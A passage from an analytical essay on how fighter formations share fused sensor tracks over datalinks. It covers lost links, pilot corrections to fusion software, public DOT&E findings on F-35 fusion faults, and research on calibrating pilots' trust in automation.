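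B still has its own sensors, and the software that merges their data still works. Its passive sensors can give a bearing if the target transmits or is warm enough to detect, but B can no longer combine that bearing with A's to find the distance. B could take a second bearing from a different position, but flying ten kilometres across the line of sight at 250 metres a second takes 40 seconds, and the method works badly if the target manoeuvres in the meantime. B's radar can measure the distance almost at once, but using it exposes B to detection. B's pilot can also fire and support a missile alone, but only with a track good enough to aim it.

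Without the link, A and B no longer know what each other's sensors are doing, so both may transmit, or neither. Voice radio can replace part of the exchange if the enemy isn't jamming it and the emission rules permit its use. One of the Gripen pilots Helldin and colleagues interviewed said that in that case each pilot would concentrate on his own situation and the team would rely more on rehearsed tactics. The four aircraft would then coordinate mainly through the plan they agreed before take-off.

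### How control passes back to the pilot

Under McDaniel's rules, an automated function that fails should prompt the pilot to take over and stay in a safe state until the pilot does. The prompt is easy enough to design, but neither silence nor transmission is a safe state for B. The crew therefore has to choose one before the mission, and the cockpit should show which is in force.

Swedish researchers asked seven specialists, including four fighter pilots, what they would do if a manned fighter lost its link with an unmanned wingman. Four would continue the mission as long as the wingman seemed to be following its plan, and two would abort it for safety. The seventh, a fighter pilot, considered destroying the wingman to protect the information on board. Losing contact with another pilot is a different matter, but the range of answers shows that software would have trouble guessing from a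 broken link what the pilot wants.

The transfer should also be as small as possible. Vogl and colleagues compared takeovers that aviators chose with ones the software forced on them, and the aviators understood the situation much better when they had the choice. A lost link forces a change, but the software can keep running B's own sensors and hand over only the decision the formation used to share, such as whether B should transmit. The pilot can then take more control if there is a reason to.

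When the link returns, both aircraft will have been carrying the same old track forward, so merging the two versions risks counting the same data twice. If B's pilot has locked the radar on something while the link was down, the software should get the pilot's consent before taking the radar back.

### Skills that need practice

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle abnormal situations, which demand the most skill. It also removes the daily practice that maintains this skill. European Security & Defence (2025) reported that the defence company Thales had warned in a paper about complacency, over-reliance and fading skills as armed forces adopt more AI.

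Vogl and colleagues give Apollo 11 as an example of a person rescuing an automated system. Neil Armstrong overrode the automatic descent in 1969 and landed the craft himself, as he had practised many times in a training vehicle. A pilot who has hardly ever directed a radar by hand would be much less prepared to take over from the software.

Nobody can expect F-35 or Gripen E pilots to match the crews who did all this by hand. Those crews needed hundreds of hours of practice, and a pilot who practised for one hour a month would take more than eight years to reach one hundred. Modern radars also don't need anyone to set the tilt and gain. The narrower skills worth keeping are noticing that a track is old, telling a duplicate track from a second aircraft, finding a lost target with one short transmission, and agreeing by voice who searches where.

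A simulator can provide this practice by cutting the link or misaligning a sensor without warning. Such sessions would also help pilots calibrate their trust by showing them what a wrong picture looks like. With a system that rarely fails in peacetime, they may otherwise first see one in combat.

### Corrections through the software

The main objection to this case is that explanations take time to read and that pilots tend to use the controls they are given. Vogl and colleagues' results support the first point. The second is Halmetoja's concern, illustrated earlier by the example of the locked radar. A pilot with more information about each track may also find more reasons, good and bad, to interfere.

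A pilot can make a correction through the software. Suppose a misaligned antenna makes aircraft 3 report every target 500 metres too far west. Aircraft 1 measures the same targets correctly, and the software assigns both sources a typical error of 200 metres. If it merges their reports, it weights them equally and puts each target 250 metres too far west, with a stated error of only 141 metres. If it does not match the reports, every target appears twice.

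A pilot who notices that one track in each pair always comes from aircraft 3 can ask the software to exclude that aircraft's sensor. This removes the 500-metre shift from the merged position, whose stated error of 200 metres is now accurate, without moving any radar. The pilot supplies a fact that the software lacked, and the software applies it to all the tracks.

If only aircraft 3 can detect some of the targets, excluding its sensor stops updates to their tracks. With the errors used above, the error in those tracks passes 300 metres after 11 seconds. A milder correction would be to keep the sensor but raise its stated error to about 540 metres to allow for the misalignment. The merged positions would then be only about 60 metres too far west, and the targets that only aircraft 3 can detect would stay on the screen, marked as poor. Saab describes a control for excluding a sensor but has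 not described one for raising its stated error.

The pilot can also exclude the wrong aircraft. If aircraft 1 has the misaligned antenna but the pilot excludes aircraft 3, the error in every position grows from 250 metres to 500. The software could reduce this risk by comparing both aircraft with a third before it accepts the change, and by showing which tracks would become less accurate. The exclusion should also be easy to reverse, and the other pilots should be able to see it, or they will wonder why part of their picture has got worse.

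The pilot can make such corrections only while the fusion software works. If it stops or has to restart in flight, the pilot needs another way to see what the aircraft's own radar detects. McDaniel's rules call for a manual backup, a second automatic system, or both for any critical function. A second copy of the same program would be a poor backup because it would probably contain the same mistake.

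## How reliable the shared picture has proved in tests

The more often the fused picture is wrong, the more a pilot needs corrections and backups. The fullest public evidence concerns the F-35 and comes from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created the office in 1983 to report only to Congress and the Secretary of Defense, according to *F-35 Still Failing to Impress*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

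In the introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2016 Annual Report* (2016), J. Michael Gilmore, its director since 2009, wrote that commanders and troops need to know what equipment can and can't do before they use it in combat, and that only realistic tests reveal this. One of his examples was a set of battlefield sensors for the US Army. The formal requirement for some of them was to produce images in which a human face was recognisable at a given distance, but in realistic tests enemy soldiers could easily spot the large antennas that sent the images back. For a fighter pilot, this view means relying on the shared picture in conditions where testers have found it accurate, and being more careful elsewhere.

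### Early faults in the F-35's fusion

The US Marine Corps declared its first F-35s ready for combat in July 2015 with Block 2B software. DOT&E's *F-35 JSF*, the fiscal 2015 chapter on the aircraft, reports that faults in fusion, electronic warfare and weapons use led to "ambiguous threat displays" and limited the pilot's ability to respond to threats. The aircraft also needed accurate coordinates from outside sources for precision attacks.

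The developers completed 12 weapon tests with this software. In 11 of them, the test controllers had to intervene for the aircraft to find, identify and attack its target. The programme also made the scenario easier in three of those 11 tests and in the twelfth, for example by changing the spacing between targets or restricting their manoeuvres. Close spacing and hard turns make it difficult to match measurements to tracks, so fusion may have been part of the problem, but DOT&E did not give a cause for each test.

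In March 2015 the developers flew an experimental version of the F-35's software, meant to correct the fusion of data both within one aircraft and between aircraft in formation. After 17 flights with three aircraft they saw some improvement, but the software still had trouble distinguishing ground targets from clutter. The programme postponed the corrections and released the previous version to the Marines. The US Air Force insisted on fixes for five faults before it would declare its own F-35s ready. Three of these faults concerned what the pilot saw about weapon targeting, radar tracking and the status of the fused data. The Marine Corps did not require the fixes.

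Gilmore told a U.S. House committee that inadequate fusion, both within a single aircraft and among several, "continues to be a problem". The F-35 programme office disagreed with the emphasis of the fiscal 2015 report but, according to POGO, accepted it as factual.

Defense Update's *Missing Links in the Kill Chain* (2017), a press account of the findings for fiscal 2016, reported that several false tracks sometimes appeared when only one enemy radar was transmitting. Tracks that had gone too long without new data disappeared, and the pilot could not recall them. Losing these tracks is serious with air-defence radars because they often transmit only briefly, and the missile battery is still there after its symbol disappears. The aircraft also passed erroneous tracks to each other over the MADL datalink, so one aircraft's mistake could reach the whole formation.

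POGO's *F-35 Continues to Stumble* describes pilots "seeing double" when the software merged data from different sensors. Some pilots switched off inputs to get rid of the extra symbols, but they also lost the second sensor's measurements, which fusion is meant to use.

Some of the false tracks began in a single sensor. A test report quoted by Business Insider found that the infrared cameras around the F-35 produced many false alarms and "false target tracks". Fusion can filter these out if another sensor covers the same place and detects nothing, but a radar may also detect nothing because the target is stealthy or outside the beam.

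The radar was unreliable as well. In its fiscal 2015 report, DOT&E counted how often the pilot had to reset the radar or the radar developed a fault that affected performance and then corrected itself. With the last Block 2B version, this happened once every 32.5 flight hours. In 215 hours of flying with a version of the next software, Block 3i, it happened once every 4.3 hours. If such events occur at random, four aircraft on a two-hour mission would have about a 22 percent chance of at least one event with the older software and 84 percent with the newer. Radar faults are separate from fusion faults, but they worsen the picture for everyone who depends on that radar.

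These results are old, and the developers meant both versions to be temporary, with Block 3F as the complete product. In its fiscal 2017 report, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, DOT&E expected many open faults to remain when Block 3F's development ended. The programme had also deleted planned test points to save time. Some were surplus, but others were needed, including some for checking the simulation planned for operational testing.

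### Lockheed Martin's evidence

In a more favourable account from 2018, Lemons and colleagues at Lockheed Martin say the last development versions dealt with the clutter from MADL data. They were well placed to know what had changed, but they published no count of false or duplicate tracks before and after the changes. They also wrote before the main operational trials began in December 2018.

Frey also pointed to missile shots that had succeeded with shared target data. The F-35 Joint Program Office's *JPO Public Statement on 2016 DOT&E Report* describes one such shot. In September 2016 an F-35B detected a low-flying drone over the White Sands range and sent targeting data over MADL to a land-based copy of a warship's combat system. The crew then fired an SM-6 missile at the drone, which was beyond their horizon.

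A shot like this tests the whole chain, from sensor to track to link to missile, and would probably fail if any part were badly wrong. A hit shows that shared data can be good enough to aim a weapon. But a shot at one drone doesn't test whether the software can separate several fighters that cross paths under jamming, and a missile with its own seeker can make up for some error in the track.

A few successes do not establish a success rate. If ten independent shots all succeed, the true rate could still be as low as 74 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Judging the shots also requires knowing how many failed and whether controllers helped, as they did in most of the 2015 weapon tests.

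The best-known figure in the F-35's favour is its kill ratio at Red Flag, a large US Air Force exercise, in early 2017, when opponents lost 20 aircraft in simulated combat for each F-35 lost. This is good evidence that any remaining faults in the shared picture did not stop the F-35s from winning under the rules of that exercise.

The ratio is much weaker evidence about fusion, because it also depends on stealth, missile range, tactics, the skill of both sides, support from other aircraft and how the referees decide who has been hit. A duplicate track might make a pilot waste one missile or spend ten seconds confused without changing the ratio. The pilot of an F-35 that the enemy can't detect has time to sort out a bad picture, whereas a Gripen pilot with the same picture might not.

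The kill ratio is also very uncertain when there are few losses. With 20 kills and one loss, the long-run ratio could plausibly be from about 3 to 1 to more than 800 to 1. With 200 kills and ten losses, the range narrows to between roughly 11 to 1 and 42 to 1. To isolate the effect of sharing data, the same pilots would have to fly similar fights with and without the datalink.

### What the operational tests covered

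Engineers use developmental tests to check whether equipment meets its specification, while in operational tests service pilots fly realistic missions against an opposing force. The F-35's initial operational testing ended in September 2023. DOT&E (2024) based its assessment of combat effectiveness on 89 open-air mission trials, 75 weapon events and 64 trials in the Joint Simulation Environment, where pilots fly virtual F-35s from cockpits inside projection domes.

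The trials had weaknesses as a test of the shared picture. The main offensive missions were meant to use two formations of four F-35s, each of a single variant. Because too few aircraft were available, 13 of the 20 valid open-air trials departed from this plan, and nine of those included at least one formation of only three. Conflicting or duplicate data has fewer chances to arise in a smaller formation, because three aircraft form only three pairs that can exchange tracks, while four aircraft form six.

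Only one of the open-air trials in which F-35s defended against manned aircraft included a fifth-generation opponent (a modern stealthy fighter). DOT&E concluded that these trials could evaluate the F-35 only against older, fourth-generation aircraft. Stealthy opponents are harder to track because sensors detect them less often and less strongly.

The two sides could not fire real missiles at each other, so a computer simulated them and placed perfectly accurate tracks of them on the F-35's displays. The computer could create a radar track even when the radar was on standby or when emission-control settings would have kept it from detecting anything. DOT&E judged that these missile warnings were very probably much better than the aircraft would provide in combat, and that they sometimes gave the F-35 an advantage. It could not say how large the effect was, because measuring real performance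 against live missiles would have been too dangerous.

In the trials against ships, the targets sailed in formation with other warships whose radars probably affected the F-35's electronic-warfare receivers. The US Navy supplied no data on where the ships were or which radars were on, so the analysts could not precisely compare the F-35s' picture with what had happened, or fully explain the performance problems they observed.

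After simulator missions, pilots also rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how well the F-35 maintained awareness of its own formation and of enemy forces. Such ratings can reveal a confusing display, but they are a poor check on accuracy because a pilot may rate a clear picture highly even when it is wrong.

DOT&E delivered its classified F-35 report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* says that Congress's two armed services committees had only brief access to the classified report. POGO obtained a censored version under the Freedom of Information Act, and Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024) reported on it that November. The censors blacked out the key effectiveness results. They left a caption that refers to track displays in the presence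 of noise jamming, but removed the display itself. The public version shows how DOT&E organised the trials and some of what went wrong, but not how accurate the shared picture was.

### Faults that came back with new software

A result from one software version may not hold for the next. DOT&E found that changes in later versions often destabilised functions that had worked before. The clearest example is version 30R08, which test pilots first flew in December 2021. The programme planned three iterations and a release to squadrons in March 2023. In February 2024 the operational testers stopped work on it, citing two critical faults and poor stability, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2024.

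By March 2026, when DOT&E published *F-35 Lightning II*, its chapter for fiscal 2025, the programme had needed at least 13 iterations of the 30R08 software. Testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on it during that fiscal year. Six were in Category I, the most severe, which covers faults that may cause death, severe injury or major damage, or that critically restrict a unit's combat readiness. Many of the 17 concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate regression testing (checking that a change has not broken something else).

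The 17 faults are weak evidence about fusion, because DOT&E did not publish a breakdown and they may concern weapons, communications or other functions. More testing also tends to produce more reports, so the count can rise without the software getting worse. The testers noticed improved stability in the latest version and began full operational missions with it in September 2025. They found these faults before the programme had released 30R08 to ordinary squadrons.

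There is even less evidence for newer aircraft. By the end of September 2025, the manufacturer had delivered 158 F-35s with new computers and displays, called Technology Refresh 3, but this configuration had not yet had a dedicated operational test. At first, these aircraft flew with software that lacked some combat functions already available on older F-35s. The screen may look familiar to a pilot who moves from an older F-35, even though the software behind it has a different test history.

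Sometimes the aircraft's mission systems become so unstable that the pilot has to reset them in flight. DOT&E warns that this could have severe consequences in combat. DOT&E does not say how long a reset takes or how much of the picture is lost. If a reset stopped one aircraft's measurements for a minute, the tracks that only it could update would get worse, as they do when a link fails.

Nobody outside the programme can tell how often this happens, because the F-35's maintenance system does not log the resets automatically and pilots have tended to underreport them after landing. In its fiscal 2024 report, DOT&E said that entering resets by hand is cumbersome and that only the contractor's field engineers have tools that can identify them. The published reliability figures therefore leave out most of this instability. For the same reason, DOT&E could not assess how much software faults reduced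 mission reliability in the initial operational tests. It has repeatedly recommended that the replacement maintenance system record every reset.

If trust should follow demonstrated performance, someone has to record the failures. The people who rely on the aircraft do not have a complete count of resets, which is a weakness in the testers' own position.

### Comparing stated errors with true ones

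Testers can check directly whether the software estimates its own errors accurately. They need target aircraft that carry accurate position recorders, and fighters that record every track with its covariance and the time. After the flight, analysts match each track to a real aircraft and compare the two positions. The F-35s in the operational trials carried a pod that recorded sensor data, threat warnings and weapon messages, so some of the equipment already exists.

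For one dimension, let e be the true error of a track at some moment and σ the error the software stated. The analysts calculate (e/σ)² for many tracks and take the average. If the stated errors are right, the average should be close to 1. In several dimensions they use

eᵀP⁻¹e

where e is the list of errors in each direction and P is the covariance. This measure scales each error by the uncertainty stated for its direction, and its average should be close to the number of dimensions, so 2 for a position on a map.

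The next table applies the one-dimensional test to some of the cases described earlier. It assumes that errors follow the normal bell curve.

| Case | Stated error | True typical error | Average of (e/σ)² | Errors smaller than stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report, counted once | 300 m | 300 m | 1 | 68% |
| The same report, counted twice | 212 m | 300 m | 2 | 52% |
| The same report, counted nine times | 100 m | 300 m | 9 | 26% |
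| Two independent reports, merged by the cautious rule | 300 m | 212 m | 0.5 | 84% |

An average well above 1 means that the software underestimates its errors. An average well below 1 means that it overestimates them, which is safer but may make it switch on a radar when the track is already good enough. The test would also show whether pilots can trust the aircraft's quality indication, if that indication depends on the covariance.

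A test needs many independent comparisons to show whether software states its error accurately. With 100 comparisons, software that does so would score between about 0.74 and 1.30 in 95 percent of tests. With 20, the range is about 0.48 to 1.71. Software that states an error of 250 metres when the true figure is 300 has an expected score of 1.44. A test with 100 comparisons would detect this about three times in four, but a test with 20 only about one time in four. Sixty readings of the same track in one minute don't count as 60 independent comparisons, because a misaligned antenna or an unexpected turn affects them all.

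A high average error score does not show what caused the errors. If the score rises only when the datalink is on, double counting or poor alignment between aircraft is a likely explanation. If one aircraft places every target too far west, its antenna or navigation is probably at fault. Analysts should therefore look at the direction of the errors as well as their size. They should also report turning and non-turning targets separately, because a good average over a long, quiet flight could hide large errors during a few manoeuvres.

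The test also works only for tracks that correspond to a real aircraft, so analysts have to count extra and missing tracks separately. Eight symbols for eight aircraft may look perfect even when one aircraft has two symbols and another has none.

The same method would work for the Gripen E. To judge the tests that Halmetoja mentions, one would need to know what they measured and how the stated errors compared with the true ones. The F-35's faults can't provide that information, because the Gripen has different sensors, software and links. The public record of F-35 faults is longer largely because an independent office has to report to Congress, so its length doesn't show that the Gripen is more reliable.

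Identification needs to be tested separately. When the software gives 90 percent confidence that an object is a certain type of fighter, it should be right about nine times in ten. Over 100 independent cases, about 84 to 96 correct answers would be consistent with that claim. For identification, the F-35 depends on its files of known radars. In the fiscal 2017 report, DOT&E warned that even after a planned upgrade, the American laboratory that prepares these files would have too few signal generators to imitate a realistic, dense array of missile systems, aircraft and radars. Identifications that are reliable with a few signals in a laboratory may be less reliable when dozens of radars transmit at once.

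## Whether pilots trust the software as much as it deserves

Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring how much pilots in a formation of crewed fighters trust tracks merged over a datalink. Such an experiment would have to record both what pilots relied on and how often the tracks were right. The accuracy of the F-35's shared picture is secret, so even a good survey of its pilots couldn't show whether they trust the picture too much or too little. The nearest evidence comes from simulator studies in which pilots worked with drones or a route planner, and from interviews about a system that keeps the F-16 from hitting the ground.

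### Confidence scores that were sometimes wrong

Scielzo and Lin (2025) report the closest experiment in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*. Both work for the simulator company CAE USA, which paid for the study. They recruited 28 people, half of them military pilots with an average of about 1,600 flight hours and half with almost no flying experience. Each participant sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four drones against enemy air defences.

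Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes. In every mission the drones detected five objects, some real targets and some decoys. The tablet showed a confidence score for each object, based on the drones' merged sensor data. Under the rules, participants were to treat a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack, but they could open each drone's data and check the score themselves.

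The researchers controlled which scores were right. According to their results section, all five were right in mission 2 and all five were wrong in mission 4. In mission 1, the first three were wrong and the last two right, while in mission 3 the first three were right and the last two wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the flight, and the tablet prompted them after 45 seconds without a rating. After each decision, they received a message showing whether they had classified the object correctly.

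Average trust was 3.82 in missions 2 and 3 and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4. Participants also followed more of the recommendations and classified more objects correctly in missions 2 and 3. People therefore trust bad scores less, at least when someone soon tells them the scores were bad.

Scielzo and Lin conclude that the first few scores determine a person's trust for the rest of the mission. The evidence for this is weaker, because mission 3 had three right scores and mission 1 only two, so participants who just counted right scores would also have trusted the scores in mission 3 more. The results section also contradicts the paper's design table, which lists all five scores in mission 3 as wrong and the first two in mission 4 as right. The table is probably wrong, since people would hardly have trusted five wrong scores so much, but a claim about first impressions depends on knowing the order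 of right and wrong scores.

This study is the most relevant to fighters because it concerns merged sensor data. But each participant worked alone with drones, and half the scores were wrong. A pilot whose software misidentifies one aircraft in fifty would have far fewer mistakes to learn from.

### One bad drone among four

If one aircraft in a formation of four supplies bad data, the pilots might also start to distrust data from the other three. Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* describes a 2009 study in which errors by unreliable parts of a system lowered people's trust in the reliable parts.

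Researchers from the US Air Force and two contractors tested 13 experienced fighter pilots for the same effect (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust*). Each pilot flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator with four drones. In four of them, one drone made an error. According to Mator and Piper's slides on the design, it fell behind the formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the error before a controller told them about it by radio. At the end of each scenario, they chose one drone to attack an important target and rated their trust in the drones and the mental effort each had required.

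The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other three, although it took more effort to manage. Giving the drones different names and supposedly different abilities made no clear difference either. Joseph Lyons, who led the study, told Dolan that the sample was small and that others need to repeat the work. With 13 pilots, a simple before-and-after comparison would detect a drop in trust half as large as the typical variation between pilots slightly less than 40% of the time. The researchers may therefore have missed some spread of distrust to the other drones.

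The pilots could blame one drone because they saw it fall behind. In a fighter formation, if aircraft 3 sends bad data, the software merges them with good data from the others, and the pilot sees only the combined picture. The pilot may then be right to distrust the whole picture, because the bad data affect every track aircraft 3 contributes to. The finding probably applies to fighters only if the cockpit shows which aircraft contributed to each track.

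### What pilots say and what they do

*Make automation G.R.E.A.T (again)*, by Donnot, Hauret and colleagues, who work for the French air force and the defence company Thales, inferred trust from pilots' behaviour. In a simulator, four Mirage 2000 pilots had to cross hostile territory, bomb a target on time and return, while staying below 10,000 feet and out of sight of enemy radar. A route planner called PathOptim offered green routes that avoided missile sites as far as possible, red ones that were fastest, and amber ones in between.

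New threats appeared during the flight. When the planner could help, the researchers counted the event as trust if the pilot used it and as undertrust if the pilot ignored it. They counted an event as overtrust if the pilot failed to update a route that needed updating, or consulted the planner about soldiers with rocket launchers, which the pilots knew it did not cover.

All four pilots bombed the target and survived. They followed one of the planner's routes for 62 to 73 percent of their flying time, but the share of events that counted as trust varied much more, from 33 to 82 percent. Pilots can therefore use the planner for similar amounts of time but differ widely in how well that use fits the situation. The trust percentages are rough, because each pilot produced only six to thirteen events, so a single event shifts a pilot's percentage by 8 to 17 points.

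Donnot and colleagues also report that trust tended to rise with use. But they counted each extra use of the planner as another event, and probably often as an instance of trust, so the counting method may have produced some of the increase.

In a US Army experiment, the trust aviators reported did not predict how much they used the automation. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 17 aviators did four tasks at once on a computer. Software could take over any of the tasks and was 70 percent reliable in some trials and 90 percent in others. The aviators used it about equally in both conditions. They accepted more of its offers to take over when their workload was high, and handed over some kinds of task more readily than others. Their scores improved with more automation,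 but they did not rate the work as less demanding.

The aviators may not have had time to notice the difference in reliability, since each trial lasted only about five minutes. If someone sees ten results from each version, the less reliable one will do at least as well as the other about one time in five. The sample was also too small to rule out a weak link between stated trust and use. Even so, F-35 pilots' survey answers about how much they trust sensor fusion may not match how often they check its tracks before acting on them.

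Scielzo and Lin's results show that it also matters when people are asked about their trust. Trust ratings during the mission had no significant relationship with how often people followed the recommendations. Ratings from a questionnaire after each mission did, with a correlation of 0.48, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variation. Participants also followed some recommendations because the rules told them to act on high scores. Similarly, Gripen pilots who follow Halmetoja's advice leave the radar to the software whether or not they trust it, so their behaviour alone would not reveal their trust.

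### How F-16 pilots came to trust an automatic pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, rolls it level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot. *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a presentation on military automation, says the system's development began in 1983 or earlier and describes "fierce resistance" from pilots.

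For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots who knew the system. The pilots trusted it mainly because it rarely intervened without need. During development, pilots had flown towards terrain, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting, and rated their anxiety. The engineers used the results to decide how long the system should wait before intervening. It intervenes when 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground, and a pilot in control would normally have pulled up by then.

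The pilots also valued the system's reliability in tests and its use of a manoeuvre they had learned in training. Two arrowheads on the head-up display move towards each other as the pull-up approaches, so the pilots could see the manoeuvre coming.

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues, 2014) gives a fuller account of the same pilots. Eleven of them plotted their trust in the system, at first and later, against what they thought it could do. They tended to start with too little trust and end just below the ideal level. The pilots estimated both values themselves, so the graph would not reveal a pilot who overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly. The researchers also warn that people who helped to develop or test a system may judge it favorably.

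Pilots in ordinary squadrons were also fairly positive. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of the study and found that most trusted the system appropriately, partly because it had saved lives. *Distrust of Automation* lists four confirmed saves by May 2017. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) report a total of 13 pilots saved in 12 aircraft.

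Trust in the system could also encourage pilots to take risks. Three of the 15 test pilots said the system would change how they flew, and one reported being more comfortable at lower heights. Pilots disagreed about the arrowheads because someone could use them to see how close to the ground they could fly. Pilots might take similar risks with a quality value on a fused track, such as firing as soon as the value reaches the minimum instead of waiting for a better track.

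### Mistakes that look like correct tracks

A pilot can usually tell what Auto-GCAS has done. A needless pull-up is obvious at once, and the rest of the squadron soon hears about a real save. Errors in sensor fusion are harder to notice, because a wrong track may look exactly like a right one on the screen. If the software labels an airliner as an enemy and the airliner turns away, the pilot may never learn of the mistake. If a missile misses, the cause could be the track, the missile or a late turn by the target. Correct tracks also attract little attention, so sensor fusion has few successes as memorable as a pilot saved from a crash.

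Pilots notice duplicate symbols and tracks that vanish, and may judge the software mainly by these faults. An update that removed all the duplicates but fixed none of the wrong identities, which are more dangerous, would probably still increase their trust.

A merged display may also make mistakes harder to notice by leaving pilots with a poorer memory of the picture. A pilot who can't remember where a track was ten seconds ago is less likely to notice that it has jumped. In Waldron's experiments, reported in *Designing information fusion*, experienced pilots and students flew simulated missions and worked out where certain places were from information on a screen, which the display had sometimes already merged. Participants had trouble recalling the places later when the information had been merged, possibly because they had needed to think less about it. The experiments did not test trust.

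### Experience, feedback and trust after an error

The 13 fighter pilots in the drone study mostly distrusted only the drone that made the error, whereas earlier research, largely with students, had found that distrust spreads beyond the system at fault. The pilots' experience or the more realistic task may explain the difference. In Scielzo and Lin's study, the pilots were more willing to trust technology in general than the other participants (3.96 versus 3.58 on a five-point scale). They were also much older (50 versus 33 on average), so the gap may have little to do with flying.

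Experience can also mislead pilots. The squadron pilots Ho and colleagues interviewed tended to blame the collision system's faults on hardware. If they were right, their trust in the software was justified, but the same habit could lead them to overlook software faults. Koltai and colleagues came across rumours that the system had failed in the crash of an aircraft that did not have it. Other pilots thought they had flown with the system when they had used a different one.

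The drone studies gave pilots feedback they would rarely get in combat, where the true identity of an aircraft that escaped may remain unknown. Scielzo and Lin's participants learned the truth after every decision, and the Air Force pilots heard about any error they had missed. A fighter formation could get similar feedback after a training flight by replaying the merged picture next to the recorded positions and identities of the participating aircraft. Each pilot could then see which wrong tracks they had acted on, and whether anything on the screen should have warned them.

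Other research has tried to guide the pilot's attention during flight. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* reports an experiment in which pilots worked on other tasks during live air-combat manoeuvres while the researchers simulated software control of the aircraft. An aid that directed the pilots' attention improved their performance, reduced their workload and increased their trust. The increase in trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the software too little before.

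Hobbs and Li write that people usually start by assuming automation is perfect and quickly lose trust when it makes a mistake. The test pilots' graphs, however, show that they began with too little trust, perhaps because test pilots learn to be sceptical. A quick loss of trust after a mistake is still plausible for fighter pilots, since Hobbs and Li cite one who expected a single mistake by the collision system to make others switch it off.

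There is much less evidence on how trust recovers. In Scielzo and Lin's first mission, two correct scores did not restore trust after three wrong ones, but being right two times out of five gave participants little reason to trust the software. Trust did start afresh in each new mission, possibly because participants had found the scores unpredictable. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) follows changes in trust over time, but during normal operation. None of these studies shows how a pilot who has fired at the wrong aircraft treats the next track, or how long the effect lasts.

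### Checking one track in ten

Pilots could test their trust by checking some of the tracks themselves. Suppose 2 percent of the displayed identities are wrong and a pilot checks one in ten at random. Of 1,000 identities, 20 are wrong, and the pilot's 100 checks find only two of those on average, even if every check is accurate. The other 18, or 1.8 percent of all identities, go unchecked.

The pilot also learns very little about how reliable the software is. With 20 tracks per mission, about one mission in three contains at least one wrong identity. But the pilot checks only two tracks per mission, so finds a mistake in about one mission in 25. After 24 missions without finding any, the pilot may be confident in a picture that was wrong in about eight of them.

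Checking the tracks with the lowest quality values can work much better, but only if those values are sound. The table assumes 100 checks per 1,000 identities and, when the quality values are sound, that 16 of the 20 mistakes are among the 100 lowest-rated tracks.

| Which tracks the pilot checks | Mistakes found | Mistakes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 2 | 1.8% |
| Lowest-rated, with a sound quality value | 16 | 0.4% |
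| Lowest-rated, with a value unrelated to the mistakes | 2 | 1.8% |
| Lowest-rated, when all the wrong tracks have high values | 0 | 2.0% |

The last case could result from double counting. Suppose an object is equally likely to be an enemy fighter or an airliner, and a sensor report is three times as likely to come from a fighter. The software should report 75 percent confidence that the object is a fighter. If it counts the same report three times, the odds rise from 3:1 to 27:1, and the reported confidence rises to 96 percent. One in four such objects is still an airliner, but a pilot who checks only doubtful tracks won't check them.

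Randomly checking a few of the highly rated tracks would guard against this. One pilot would find too few mistakes to draw any conclusion, so a squadron would have to combine results from many flights. The checks also need independent evidence, such as a camera image or a controller's flight plan. Asking a wingman doesn't help if the wingman's screen shows the same merged track.

### An experiment with four pilots

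An experiment on formations could put 16 groups of four pilots in linked simulators running realistic fusion software. Each group would fly twelve 15-minute missions. Each mission would have 20 tracks, one of them with a wrong identity, for an error rate of 5 percent. At 2 percent, a group would encounter a wrong identity only about once every two or three missions, and the experiment would take much longer.

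The wrong track would have a low quality value in six missions, as it should, and a misleadingly high one in the other six, as it might after double counting. Half the groups would start with the sound values and half with the misleading ones, and nobody would tell them which they had. Eight of the 16 groups, four from each order, would see the true identities after every mission, and the other eight would see them only at the end.

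The simulator would record whether pilots fired, checked a track, asked for another measurement or took over a radar. At intervals, pilots would also say how likely they thought a particular identity was to be right. Researchers could then compare what pilots said with what they did, and both with the truth.

The main result would be how often pilots act on a track without checking it, when the track is right and when it is wrong. If they did so for 95 percent of the right tracks and 90 percent of the wrong ones, they would be trusting wrong tracks almost as often as right ones. If they did so for only 30 percent of the wrong tracks, they would be distinguishing the two well.

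The analysis should treat each group as one unit, because pilots who talk to each other influence one another's trust. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) examines how trust in autonomous systems passes between people, and radio recordings would show whether one pilot's doubts spread to the other three. With 16 groups, the comparison of sound and misleading quality values would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect three quarters as large as its typical variation between groups. The feedback comparison, with eight groups in each condition, would need an effect about twice as large for the same chance of detection.

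To study whether trust recovers, the researchers could have a controller announce halfway through the last six missions that the software had misidentified an aircraft. They would then count how many tracks the pilots checked in the remaining missions and see whether the number returned to its earlier level.

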